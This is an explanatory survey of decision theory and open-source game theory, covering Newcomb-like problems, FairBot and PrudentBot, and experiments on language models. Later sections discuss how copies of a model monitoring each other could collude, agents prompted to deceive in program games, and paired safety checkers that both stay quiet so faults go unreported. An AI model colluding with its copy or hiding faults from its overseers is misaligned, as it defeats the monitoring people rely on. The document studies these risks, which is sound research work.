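*Newcomb's problem*, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, raises the same disagreement. An agent faces a box containing $1,000 and a closed box, and may take either the closed box alone or both. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would take both. If the predictor is right with probability r, the evidential value of taking only the closed box is r × $1,000,000, and that of taking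 both is (1 − r) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking only the closed box therefore has the higher evidential value whenever r exceeds 0.5005, which is only slightly better than chance.

A causal agent takes both boxes, because the money is either already in the closed box or not, and the second box adds $1,000 either way. Schwarz gives a subtler argument for the same choice, in which a friend has looked inside the closed box. Whatever the friend saw, the agent would rationally prefer to take both boxes if it had the same information. It seems odd for an agent to choose against a preference it knows it would have if it were better informed.

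### A case against evidential theory

Evidential agents do well in those two examples, but they can also pay good money for good news. Suppose that an agent may have a scandal on its hands that would cost it $150 million. A perfect predictor sends it a letter asking for $100 million, and does so only if exactly one of the following is true:

- There is no scandal, and the agent will pay on receiving the letter.
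- There is a scandal, and the agent will not pay on receiving the letter.

The agent knows all this when it opens the letter. If it pays, there must be no scandal, and it loses $100 million. If it refuses, there must be a scandal, and it loses $150 million. An evidential agent therefore pays, even though paying can't prevent the scandal, which exists or doesn't exist regardless of how the agent responds.

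Agents with this habit lose more on average than agents that refuse to pay. Suppose the chance of a scandal is 1%. Agents that refuse receive the letter only when there is a scandal, and lose 0.01 × $150 million = $1.5 million on average. Agents that pay lose the same amount to scandals, but they also receive the letter in the other 99% of cases and hand over $100 million each time, so their average loss is $100.5 million. Philosophers call this case *XOR blackmail*, after the logical operation "exactly one of the two".

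An older example, the smoking lesion, illustrates the same point without a predictor. In this example, a lesion causes both cancer and a taste for smoking, and smoking itself does no harm. An evidential agent may give up the pleasure of smoking to avoid evidence that it has the lesion, even though abstaining doesn't affect whether it has one.

### Choosing a policy

Refusing to pay is the better habit, even though paying looks better once the letter is open. Wei Dai's *updateless decision theory* starts from this observation. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. An updateless agent scores whole policies using the probabilities it had before it observed anything, then takes the action that the best policy assigns to what it actually sees. In XOR blackmail, the policy of refusing loses $1.5 million and the policy of paying loses $100.5 million,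 so the agent refuses. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that updateless theory "systematically outperforms causal decision theory". In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), they took policy selection and logical counterfactuals as the two ideas worth building on. Logical counterfactuals concern what a change in one program's output would imply for other programs.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, made that second idea the centre of a theory. A *functional* agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks, "Which output of this very function would yield the best outcome?" If a copy or a predictor evaluates the same function, its result changes too in the imagined world. The philosopher William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, writes the theory in the same form as the other two, with a dagger for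 the new kind of supposition:

V(a) = Σ P(s † a) × U(a, s)

Here P(s † a) is the probability that s would be true if the agent's algorithm were to output a. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) compares the theories by how much of the real world each alters to build its hypothetical one. Causal decision theory alters the least, evidential decision theory alters a lot, and functional decision theory is in between.

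In most of the standard puzzles, a functional or updateless agent makes the same choice as either a causal or an evidential agent. It differs from both when the boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent. The agent sees $1,000 in one box and $1,000,000 in the other, and must decide whether to take both or leave the $1,000 behind. A causal agent takes both. So does an evidential agent, because it can already see the contents and its choice gives no further evidence about them. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, agents with a policy of taking only the large box, whatever they see, average 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Agents with a policy of taking both average 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, because they nearly always find the large box empty. An updateless agent therefore takes only the large box even when it can see that both are full. One time in a hundred, it sees that the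 large box is empty, takes only that box, and leaves with nothing.

*Parfit's hitchhiker* is a more ordinary case of the same kind. A driver who is good at reading people will rescue a traveller stranded in the desert only if the traveller will pay on reaching town. Once in town, a selfish causal or evidential agent has no reason to pay. The driver foresees this and leaves the agent in the desert.

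| Case | Causal agent | Evidential agent | Functional or updateless agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma with an exact copy | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Newcomb's problem | Takes both boxes | Takes one box | Takes one box |
| XOR blackmail, on receiving the letter | Refuses | Pays | Refuses |
| Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, both full | Takes both boxes | Takes both boxes | Takes one box |

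### The five-and-ten problem

All these calculations assume that someone outside the problem has already described it and specified the payoff of each action. A program with access to its own code has to work out the payoffs itself, and it can go wrong even in a problem with no predictors or copies.

Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that wants only money and can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. If it can work out that it will take the five, it assigns probability 0 to taking the ten. The evidential formula then requires P(s | ten), which is P(s and ten) divided by P(ten), or 0/0.

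Switching from probabilities to proofs makes things worse. Suppose the agent knows its own source code and spends a long time searching for a proof of some statement of the form "if I take the five, I get x, and if I take the ten, I get y", with x greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten by default. One would expect the search to fail, since ten dollars is more than five. Now let P be the statement "if the agent takes the five, it gets 5, and if it takes the ten, it gets 0", and consider the following argument:

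1. Suppose there is a proof of P.
2. The search finds it, and the agent takes the five, because 5 is more than 0.
3. The agent gets 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent does not take the ten. In logic, an if-then statement with a false condition counts as true, so "if it takes the ten, it gets 0" is true as well.
5. So if P has a proof, P is true.

The agent's own theory can carry out this argument. By Löb's theorem, a theory that proves "if P is provable then P" also proves P. So there is a proof of P, which Demski and Garrabrant call a *spurious proof*, and given enough time the agent finds it and takes the five. The agent takes the five because it has proved that the ten is worthless, but the proof is valid only because the agent takes the five. Further thought does not help the agent, since every step of the proof is correct.

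The obvious repairs have not worked in general. One is for the agent to search for proofs about what its actions lead to, shortest first, and take whichever action comes out better. It would take the ten here, because "taking the ten yields ten" has a very short proof. But when the environment is harder to predict, the correct proof gets longer while the spurious one hardly changes in length, so the agent can find the spurious proof first and act on it.

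Another suggestion is that a real machine can never be certain what it will do, so the agent never has to divide by zero. Demski and Garrabrant reply that this makes the counterfactuals well defined without making them sensible. Consider an agent that is confident it always takes the left path. It would take the right path only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, in which case it would be insane and likely to do harm. It therefore concludes that taking the right path is dangerous and keeps taking the left one.

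One could also force the agent to try each action occasionally, so that it learns what the alternatives lead to. Demski and Garrabrant find that agents that learn this way still get some cases wrong. The near-copy prisoner's dilemma seems to be one. When a random number generator makes the agent defect, its copy still cooperates and the agent gets 3, so the agent learns that defecting is better than cooperating. But if it then defects on purpose, its copy defects too, because it has learned the same thing.

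People pick up the ten-dollar bill without this trouble, which suggests that they do something nobody has yet written down. Demski and Garrabrant think the answer looks easy to us because we see the problem from outside. We define it as a function from agents to results and can swap in another agent when one does badly, but the agent inside the problem has no such function to inspect.

### What counts as a copy

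The functional theorist needs to know which other parts of the world would change if the agent's algorithm had a different output. An exact copy of the agent would change too. Soares and Fallenstein asked about harder cases, such as a program that runs the same algorithm in a different programming language, or one that does the same thing only 98% of the time, but they had no answer. Yudkowsky and Soares also left the problem open.

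An evidential agent needs only the number q, though somebody still has to estimate it. A functional agent has to distinguish a match that comes from a shared computation from one that is mere correlation, and MacAskill argues that no such distinction exists in the world. Two pocket calculators could be identical except that the second displays a minus sign exactly when the first does not. They run different algorithms if the minus sign means the same to the users of both, but the same algorithm if the second calculator's users read the sign the other way round. The physical facts don't settle whether the algorithms are the same, so MacAskill concludes that they cannot settle what a functional agent ought to do either.

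MacAskill adds that most predictors would not need to run anything like the agent's algorithm. If Scots tend to take one box and the English both, a predictor could just ask where the agent comes from. On the natural reading, a functional agent treats this as a mere correlation and takes both boxes, although the appeal of taking one box motivated the theory. The theory's advice also seems to change abruptly between similar cases. If a brain condition leads people to take one box and also, through some blind mechanism, puts money in it, a functional agent takes both. If a person instead examines the agent's brain and puts in the money by hand, the agent is presumably supposed to take one box. It is hard to see why the extra person should make such a difference, or how clever the person would have to be.

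The supposition is also hard to make sense of. If an algorithm outputs "one box", then "this algorithm outputs 'both boxes'" is a mathematical falsehood, like denying that 6,288 + 1,048 = 7,336. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, compares supposing it with proof by contradiction, the one place where mathematicians regularly suppose false things. In such a proof, whatever follows from the supposition counts as what would be true, and everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. By that standard, if the agent took both boxes, the large box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars. Schwarz knows of no good model of impossible suppositions that avoids this problem.

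*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) argues that the difficulty is specific to functional theory. A causal theorist holds fixed which things causally depend on the act, but not the initial conditions of the world, and so never has to imagine an agent performing one act when its past determines another. Abram Demski, in a reply to MacAskill, takes the opposite view, that functional theorists are directly confronting a problem that other theories also have. The five-and-ten problem supports Demski, at least for evidential theory, because an evidential agent that can prove what it will do ends up dividing by zero.

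### Whether the wrong counterfactuals are dangerous

Soares and Fallenstein argue that this philosophical dispute matters for safety. Causal reasoning seems to them powerful enough to support systems smarter than people, but they warn that such systems "could systematically act in undesirable ways", even if they are otherwise aligned with human interests. They add that practical agents will have to deal with others who act on imperfect but well-informed predictions of what those agents will do.

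Blackmail illustrates the worry better than Newcomb's problem does. Suppose an AI system looks after a hospital's records, and an attacker threatens to destroy $10 million worth of them unless it pays $1 million. If the attacker means it, a causal agent pays, because the threat has already been made and paying costs less than losing the records. Anyone who can predict this has a reason to threaten the hospital, while an agent that would predictably refuse gets fewer threats. The causal agent's way of choosing therefore makes the hospital a target, even though the agent wants only what is good for the hospital.

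Schwarz, who refereed the functional decision theory paper for a philosophy journal, considers refusing to pay a blackmailer insane. In Schwarz's view, someone who can avoid ruin by paying one dollar, just once, should pay. A different kind of person would probably not have received the threat, but Schwarz considers this irrelevant because "not being blackmailed" is no longer among the options. Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

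In MacAskill's harsher case, *Bomb*, an agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent, and put a bomb in Left only if the simulation chose Right. She left a note that she predicted Right. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion. Nobody else is alive, so the agent has no reputation to protect. A functional agent takes Left even though it can see the bomb, because if its algorithm outputs "Left", then the simulation did too, and there is no bomb. MacAskill thinks that any acceptable theory must satisfy *guaranteed payoffs*, the principle that an agent that is certain what each option will bring should take the one it values most.

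Demski replies that nobody should pose a decision problem without saying how agents come to be in it. Scored from the beginning, a policy of taking Left is free except for a one-in-10²⁴ chance of death, whereas a policy of taking Right almost always costs $100. Left is therefore the better policy unless the agent values its life at more than $10²⁶. Another reply to MacAskill is that the story is ambiguous about whether the simulated agent saw a bomb. If it did not, an agent that sees one knows the predictor has made one of its rare mistakes, and the best policy is to take Left when there is no bomb and Right when there is. The gruesome result follows only if the simulated agent also saw a bomb.

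MacAskill also suspected that an agent that chooses by its earlier probabilities would ignore what it has since learned. If it expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but then found that it preferred hummus, it would still have to order avocado. Demski answers that a policy can depend on information. By the original probabilities, "order whichever I turn out to like" is a better policy than "order avocado", so an updateless agent orders hummus. Updating on evidence and following the best policy lead to different choices only when someone else's behaviour depends on the policy.

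This reply makes updateless theory more coherent than its critics allow, at least for a single agent in a fully described problem, but it doesn't make the theory's recommendation in Bomb easier to accept. It also depends on the agent's original probabilities being reasonable. If the agent started with a badly wrong estimate of how common predictors are, it could keep making sacrifices for situations that never arise.

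### What the designer should want

Functional decision theorists often argue that their theory is better because agents who follow it end up richer. MacAskill and Schwarz both reply that this depends on how one measures success. Among agents who see two full transparent boxes, those who take both leave with more. Functional agents are richer overall because they more often get to see a full box. One can also invent an environment that favours any kind of agent. For example, functional agents would do worse than others if somebody punished them for following their theory.

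Schwarz also describes a case in which no one is trying to punish agents who follow functional decision theory. An agent is deciding whether to have children, which she knows would make her miserable. Her father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory had recommended against having children, she would probably not exist, and she would rather exist miserably than not at all. If she follows functional decision theory, she therefore has children and is miserable. An agent in the same position who follows causal decision theory does not have children and lives happily.

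*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) tries to make the scoring explicit by defining a theory's performance as what would happen if an intervention, such as education or policy, made a whole population follow it. Under certain assumptions, the theory that performs best by this measure is a new one, *personal decision theory*, in which agents maximise a subjective model of their own counterfactual utility. A formal measure makes the comparison clearer, but people still have to agree that it is the right measure.

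For someone building an AI system, Schwarz's more useful suggestion is to keep the decision rule and change what the agent wants. Suppose that each player in the prisoner's dilemma cares about the other's payoff as much as its own. Mutual cooperation is then worth 2 + 2 = 4 to each, a single defection 3 + 0 = 3, and mutual defection 1 + 1 = 2. Cooperating is better whether the other player cooperates (4 against 3) or defects (3 against 2), so a causal agent cooperates without needing a theory of copies.

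This answers a good part of the agenda's worry. Two copies of a system that want the same good things for the same people are not in a prisoner's dilemma. That arises only if they want different things, as when two companies each deploy a copy to bargain for them. Schwarz's remedy for blackmail is less attractive, because it makes the agent proud or vengeful enough to prefer harming both itself and the blackmailer to giving in. That may well work, but these are odd traits to build into a machine that people will sometimes need to correct.

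MacAskill's alternative is to apply causal theory to everything, including dispositions and rules as well as acts. One can then hold that defecting is the right act but that the right sort of agent to be is one that cooperates, if others can tell what sort of agent they are dealing with. A designer who reasons causally will often build a system that refuses threats, without needing functional theory, because the design comes before the predictions and influences them. But the resulting program does not choose each act by its causal consequences, and the agenda's question is which program to build. MacAskill expects the answer to be far messier than any of the theories, and to depend on facts about the world and on the agent's computing power.

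Causal decision theory also has problems when others can predict the agent. Schwarz discusses two 2021 papers, one by Oesterheld and Conitzer and one by Gallow, which suggest that causal agents choose badly in some sequences of decisions. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, a seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may take at most one. The seller has put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. Because she can't have predicted that the buyer would take both boxes, a causal buyer always thinks at least one box is at least 50% likely to contain $3. It expects to get at least $1.50 for $1, so it buys that box. But the box it buys contains money only a quarter of the time, so it loses 25 cents on average. If the seller offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents the day before, the buyer will foresee this loss and pay,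 although it could have kept its money by declining both offers.

Before developers release a model, they run many copies of it through test scenarios and decide what to allow it to do based partly on what the copies did. Schwarz's claim that Newcomb's problem practically never arises in a world like ours is therefore less convincing for software, though it is reasonable for people, whom nobody can copy or simulate in detail.

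### What language models do

Researchers can now put these problems to language models instead of imagining artificial agents that face them. In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues released a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems, in which an agent's decision is informative about the behaviour of similar agents. Some questions test whether a model understands the decision theories, for example by asking what an agent following causal decision theory would do in a given scenario. Others ask what the model itself would choose or recommend. Models that understood the theories better tended to favour evidential over causal decision theory.

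The dataset is now called DTBench. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress on benchmarks, it contains 537 multiple-choice questions, most of them written by Oesterheld. Of these, 407 have objectively correct answers and 130 measure attitudes. Random guessing scores 40% on the questions with correct answers. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 scores 98% on them. The best models can therefore work out what each theory implies, and the remaining question is which theory they follow.

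Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, replicates the 2024 finding with newer models. It also finds that models agree with evidential theory more when they use more computation to answer. But the attitude questions only distinguish causal from evidential answers, and functional theory agrees with evidential theory on most of them, so Anthropic also looked at 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 explicitly worked out what functional theory or a closely related theory would recommend. In 90 of them, the model concluded that functional and evidential theory agreed, and it always chose their shared answer. In the other 12, it concluded that functional theory agreed with causal theory instead, and it chose the functional answer in 10.

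Only those 12 cases distinguish a functional reasoner from an evidential one, and no expert had labelled what functional theory implies in them. One of them is the XOR blackmail problem with the $100 million letter. Mythos 5 refused to pay and gave the standard reasons, but it also recognised the problem from the paper by Yudkowsky and Soares, recalled that they argue for refusing, and noted that the expected answer was "no". At least some of the apparent preference may come from familiarity with the literature.

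Models behave differently when they play games than when they answer questions about them. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), pairs of agents built on language models played games such as the prisoner's dilemma and typically defected. When the agents received a score for how similar they were to each other, they began to cooperate as the score rose. An evidential agent would behave roughly this way as q increases, although a model might also cooperate because it treats similarity as a reason to be friendly. The setting is realistic because many deployed agents share a design or an underlying model, or learned from overlapping data.

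It is not obvious which disposition people should want. Anthropic points out that models inclined towards evidential theory might be better at cooperating with one another without communicating. That could make it easier for other agents to cooperate with them, but it could also make it riskier to use one copy of a model to monitor another. A monitor that reasons causally has less reason to be lenient towards its copy in the hope that the copy is being lenient too. Causal reasoning, which Soares and Fallenstein presented as the hazard, may therefore be the safer trait for a developer who relies on copies to check each other.

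Training may push models towards causal reasoning, whatever developers prefer. Anthropic cites arguments that reinforcement learning favours it because many training algorithms select for actions that cause high reward. In the near-copy dilemma, for example, suppose a training run samples many answers from one model and scores each by its average payoff against the others. A defecting answer scores 1 more than a cooperating one, however many of the others cooperate, so training strengthens defection until the model always defects. The model then earns 1 per game, half of what it would earn if it always cooperated.

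## Cooperation between agents that can read each other's code

Newcomb's problem requires an accurate predictor. It is hard to say how anyone could predict a person that well, but an obvious way to predict a program is to read its code. A program's owner can also show the code to others before a deal, run many copies of it, and commit to a course of action by handing the decision to code that will carry it out regardless. Ordinary game theory doesn't assume that players can do any of this, so in the prisoner's dilemma (2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 against 0 when only one defects), neither player can make its cooperation depend on the other's.

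Russell and colleagues cite work on agents that can read each other's code when discussing their validity question about correlated behaviour. MIRI's *New Paper* (2014) describes one of the cited papers, by Patrick LaVictoire and others, as a shortened version of a longer study discussed below. In 2025 UK AISI listed "Open-Source Game Theory, Collusion and Commitment" as an open area in its Alignment Project. AISI reasons that AI systems may be better than people at committing themselves, because they may be able to share some of their code or written reasoning as evidence of what they will do.

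### Programs that recognise themselves

In open-source game theory, a player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other's source code as input and outputs an action. A *program equilibrium*, which Moshe Tennenholtz defined in 2004, is a Nash equilibrium of this game, meaning a set of programs, one per player, such that no player could do better by submitting a different program.

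The simplest cooperative example is a program with one rule:

Cooperate if the opponent's source code is identical to mine. Otherwise defect.

If both players submit a program that cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against anything else, each gets a payoff of 2. A player that submits a different program faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium of this one-shot prisoner's dilemma, which it cannot be when players choose actions directly.

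In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) give the name CliqueBot to a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, and object that it is brittle. If two programmers have the same idea but one names a variable x and the other y, their programs defect against each other. A population of such programs would resemble "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but would then have to work out in advance which ones deserve cooperation.

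If two agents each run the other's program to see what it does, neither ever finishes, because each program simulates the other simulating it.

### FairBot and PrudentBot

Barasz and colleagues avoid both problems with FairBot, a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. The proofs are in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers. As long as PA proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no program can exploit it.

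Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even if different people wrote them in different programming languages. This result is less obvious, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which seems circular. Let A be the statement "the first FairBot cooperates with the second", and let B be "the second FairBot cooperates with the first".

1. If PA proves A, the second FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, so B is true. In the same way, if PA proves B, then A is true.
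2. If PA proves "A and B", it proves A and it proves B.
3. So if PA proves "A and B", then A and B are both true.
4. PA can carry out this argument itself. By Löb's theorem, which turns a proof of "if P is provable, then P" into a proof of P, PA proves "A and B".
5. Both searches succeed, and both programs cooperate.

Löb's theorem helps agents that can read each other's code cooperate, though it also stopped one agent from trusting its successor and led another to take five dollars instead of ten.

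FairBot has a weakness, at least if the payoffs in the table are all that matters. It also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, although it could defect and get 3 instead of 2. PrudentBot corrects this by requiring two proofs before it cooperates:

- a proof in PA that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot;
- a proof in PA+1 that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

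PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent. PrudentBot needs this axiom to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects because it searches for a proof in PA that DefectBot cooperates and doesn't find one. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so the search is certain to fail only if PA is consistent, and PA cannot prove its own consistency.

| Opponent | PrudentBot's action | Opponent's action | Payoffs, PrudentBot's first |
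|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | 2, 2 |
| Another PrudentBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | 2, 2 |
| CooperateBot | Defects | Cooperates | 3, 0 |
| DefectBot | Defects | Defects | 1, 1 |

Barasz and colleagues prove that programs of this kind need the test against a third program, even though it looks clumsy. Suppose a program checks only how its opponent treats it. If it provably cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot provably cooperates in return, so the program can't distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot. It must therefore cooperate with both or with neither.

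Barasz and colleagues defend taking advantage of CooperateBot with the example of someone who has a cold and is deciding whether to go out. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. The two are technically in a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, yet nobody feels obliged to repay it by infecting their friends. The example works because nobody cares about the welfare of a virus. A trusting customer who never checks a bill is also an unconditional cooperator, and PrudentBot would overcharge that customer every time. Barasz and colleagues accept that the payoffs would be different if the agent cared enough about the other party, so a designer who wants PrudentBot to treat trusting people well has to include concern for them in its utilities.

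No program, including PrudentBot, is the best possible, because for any program X, somebody could write an opponent that defects against X and cooperates with every other program. Barasz and colleagues also describe TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, and so defects against programs that sensibly defect against DefectBot. They doubt that such programs would arise naturally, but they found no satisfactory definition of "optimal" that excludes them.

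### When the search has a limit

FairBot and PrudentBot, as defined so far, may search through infinitely many proofs. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies programs that stop searching after checking every proof of up to k characters. (Stuart Russell also co-wrote the 2015 priorities.) The bounded version of FairBot is DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Its mirror image is CUPOD, "cooperate unless proof of defection".

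The outcome can depend on k, the maximum proof length in characters. With k = 10, CUPOD cooperates with DefectBot because no proof about DefectBot is that short. With k equal to a billion, it finds a proof that DefectBot defects, so it defects too.

When k is large, two CUPODs defect against each other and two DUPOCs cooperate, even though CUPOD seems kinder because it cooperates by default and never exploits its opponent. The argument for FairBot explains both results, since a bounded version of Löb's theorem implies that the programs will produce whichever outcome they are trying to prove. Critch and colleagues presented the DUPOC case to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members, who discussed it in small groups for around five minutes. Around 95% guessed that the search would run out without finding a proof and the programs would defect.

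Critch and colleagues argue that two human institutions that cooperate only because neither understands the other well enough to expect betrayal may stop cooperating once they become transparent to each other. Before revealing how they work, they would do better to adopt a policy of cooperating when they see evidence that the other will cooperate.

Experts also get these cases wrong. One program in the 2022 paper, meant as a defence against exploitation, defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". As an easy exercise, the paper asks what the program does against CooperateBot, and it gives mutual cooperation as the answer. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that for large k the program defects against everyone. If there were a short proof that the program defects, then "if I cooperate, my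 opponent defects" would be true simply because the program does not cooperate. The program would find a proof of that statement and defect. By Löb's theorem, it does defect. The five-and-ten agent makes the same mistake.

Duclaux and colleagues, whose work the Alignment Project funded, also settle what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD, which the 2022 paper left open. They show that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, so the two must take opposite actions, and DUPOC never cooperates with a defector. Critch and colleagues had considered this argument but found a gap, because the swap does not extend to the proof checker inside the programs. Duclaux and colleagues close the gap with a proof system that treats the two words symmetrically, and their result holds for that system.

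Bounded PrudentBots are harder to analyze. PrudentBot has to prove that its opponent's search for a proof fails, and proving that no proof of up to k characters exists may itself take more than k characters. Barasz and colleagues expected all their theorems to hold for bounded programs with the right parameters. In the version that Duclaux and colleagues study, which has the same limit for both of its searches, nobody knows whether PrudentBot can find the proof within that limit. If it can, it cooperates with DUPOC and with its own copy; otherwise, all of them defect. Showing that it can would settle an open problem in logic about how long a proof of consistency has to be.

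The time needed to search for a proof is a practical obstacle. The programs in the 2022 paper try every string in alphabetical order. With an alphabet of 50 characters, there are about 10³⁴ strings of length 20, and a useful proof is far longer. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorems don't depend on the search order, so two programs that try the right proof first would cooperate within a fraction of a second. This helps if the designers agreed on a format beforehand, but then the programs lose some of the flexibility that made them better than CliqueBot.

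### Running the opponent's program

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that proving facts about an opponent may be hopeless if the opponent is a large neural network. A program can simulate its opponent without understanding it, but two programs that simulate each other can regress endlessly. Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) offers a way to stop this regress. The program cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the opponent playing against it and copies what the opponent does.

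When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually a simulated program cooperates without simulating its opponent. The program that simulated it copies that choice, as does every program further up the chain, so both players cooperate. If ε is 0.05, each player's chain contains 19 simulations on average. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that two such programs cooperate even if they use different values of ε.

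Unlike FairBot, this program is slightly exploitable. A player that always defects against it gets 3 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 2ε, or 1.1 here. A player that cooperates gets 2, so exploiting the program is worthwhile only if ε is above one half.

The method fails with three players. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε, each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. For small ε that is nearly two, so the simulations can multiply without end. Cooper and colleagues fix this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which each program uses to determine beforehand how many levels of simulation to run. They also prove that without shared random numbers, programs that rely on simulation cannot reach some of the equilibria that Tennenholtz's theory allows.

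### Unequal bargains and threats

That theory allows many equilibria. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any payoffs the players could reach by acting independently, provided each player gets at least what it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, this minimum is 1.

Suppose the row player's program cooperates three times in four and defects the rest of the time, provided that the column player's program always cooperates in return. The column player submits a program that does so, and each program defects against any other program. The row player averages ¾ × 2 + ¼ × 3 = 2.25, and the column player averages ¾ × 2 + ¼ × 0 = 1.5. This outcome is unfair, but it is a program equilibrium because a player who switched to a different program would get at most 1. If both players submit the row player's program, neither program meets the other's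 condition, so both defect and each player gets 1.

Readable code therefore solves the problem of trust but not of bargaining. Barasz and colleagues note that in more complicated games, the natural counterparts of FairBot and PrudentBot have to negotiate over which good outcome to choose, and the theory does not determine how the negotiation should end. They expect more trouble when three agents must divide a prize by majority agreement, since any two can combine against the third.

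Each of these equilibria also depends on a threat to defect against anyone who submits the wrong program. Code makes threats believable for the same reason it makes promises believable. The attacker who threatened to destroy a hospital's records would be more convincing with a program that provably destroys them unless the hospital pays. The hospital could reply with a program that provably never pays, but this deters only an attacker who reads it before committing. If both commit before reading, the attacker's program destroys the records and neither side gains.

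### Language models as players

For a long time, programs were bad at reading other programs. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 prisoner's dilemma tournament in which every entry received its opponent's source code. Analysing the code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it. Language models offer an approach between proof and simulation, because they can read a program and predict what it will probably do. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) treats them as approximate interpreters of other agents' code. In the dictator game study, the strategies are written in ordinary prose rather than code, and a language model interprets them.

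Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, measured how well models read such programs. They asked models whether each of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, taken from a public library, would cooperate in all ten rounds against an unconditional cooperator. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when they removed comments and revealing class names from the code. It was right 84% of the time when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, so it was not just recognising labels such as "tit for tat".

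They then had copies of another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. A run had ten stages. In each stage, each agent wrote a program, and the two programs played ten rounds. From the second stage on, the agents could read their opponent's previous program before writing their own. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. They made ten runs for each pairing, in the prisoner's dilemma and in the Coin Game, where players move around a grid and can pick up coins at each other's expense.

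The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs to simulate a population in which successful types spread. Both the cooperative and the deceptive type could persist in the prisoner's dilemma, but the plain payoff-maximisers took over in the Coin Game.

This experiment is weaker evidence for program equilibrium than it may appear. The programs inspected their opponents' code much more in the first stage than afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma they settled into simple variants of tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move and needs only the history of play. Ten rounds are enough for ordinary reciprocity to work, and discussions of tit for tat are common in training data. The experiment shows that models can read strategic code and respond to it, but not that reading it made them cooperate.

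Duclaux and colleagues instead use language models to write proofs about the players. Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of Lean over about two months, and Lean's checker verified every theorem. The players were eight simple programs, including DUPOC, CUPOD, CooperateBot and DefectBot, in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. Two pairings depend on the open problem about consistency proofs, and the main analysis assumes that the proof searches in those pairings fail.

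The game has 21 basic equilibria in three groups. Players always cooperate in the first group, always defect in the second, and cooperate some of the time in the third, which contains a single equilibrium. DUPOC is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and both players choose it with a probability of at least one in nine in each. Simulated populations in which higher-scoring programs spread always ended in full cooperation, and about 96% did under the opposite assumption about the open problem.

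### Collusion between systems that check each other

Developers do not always want AI systems to cooperate. Some safety plans have one model monitor another, or have two models argue against each other while a person judges. Suppose two systems review each other's work, and each earns a reward for reporting the other's faults. Each may do better by reporting, whether or not the other reports, yet both may prefer neither reporting to both reporting. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which "cooperation" means that both keep quiet and the faults go unreported. Results on how agents can reach mutual cooperation therefore also describe a way that a safety check can fail.

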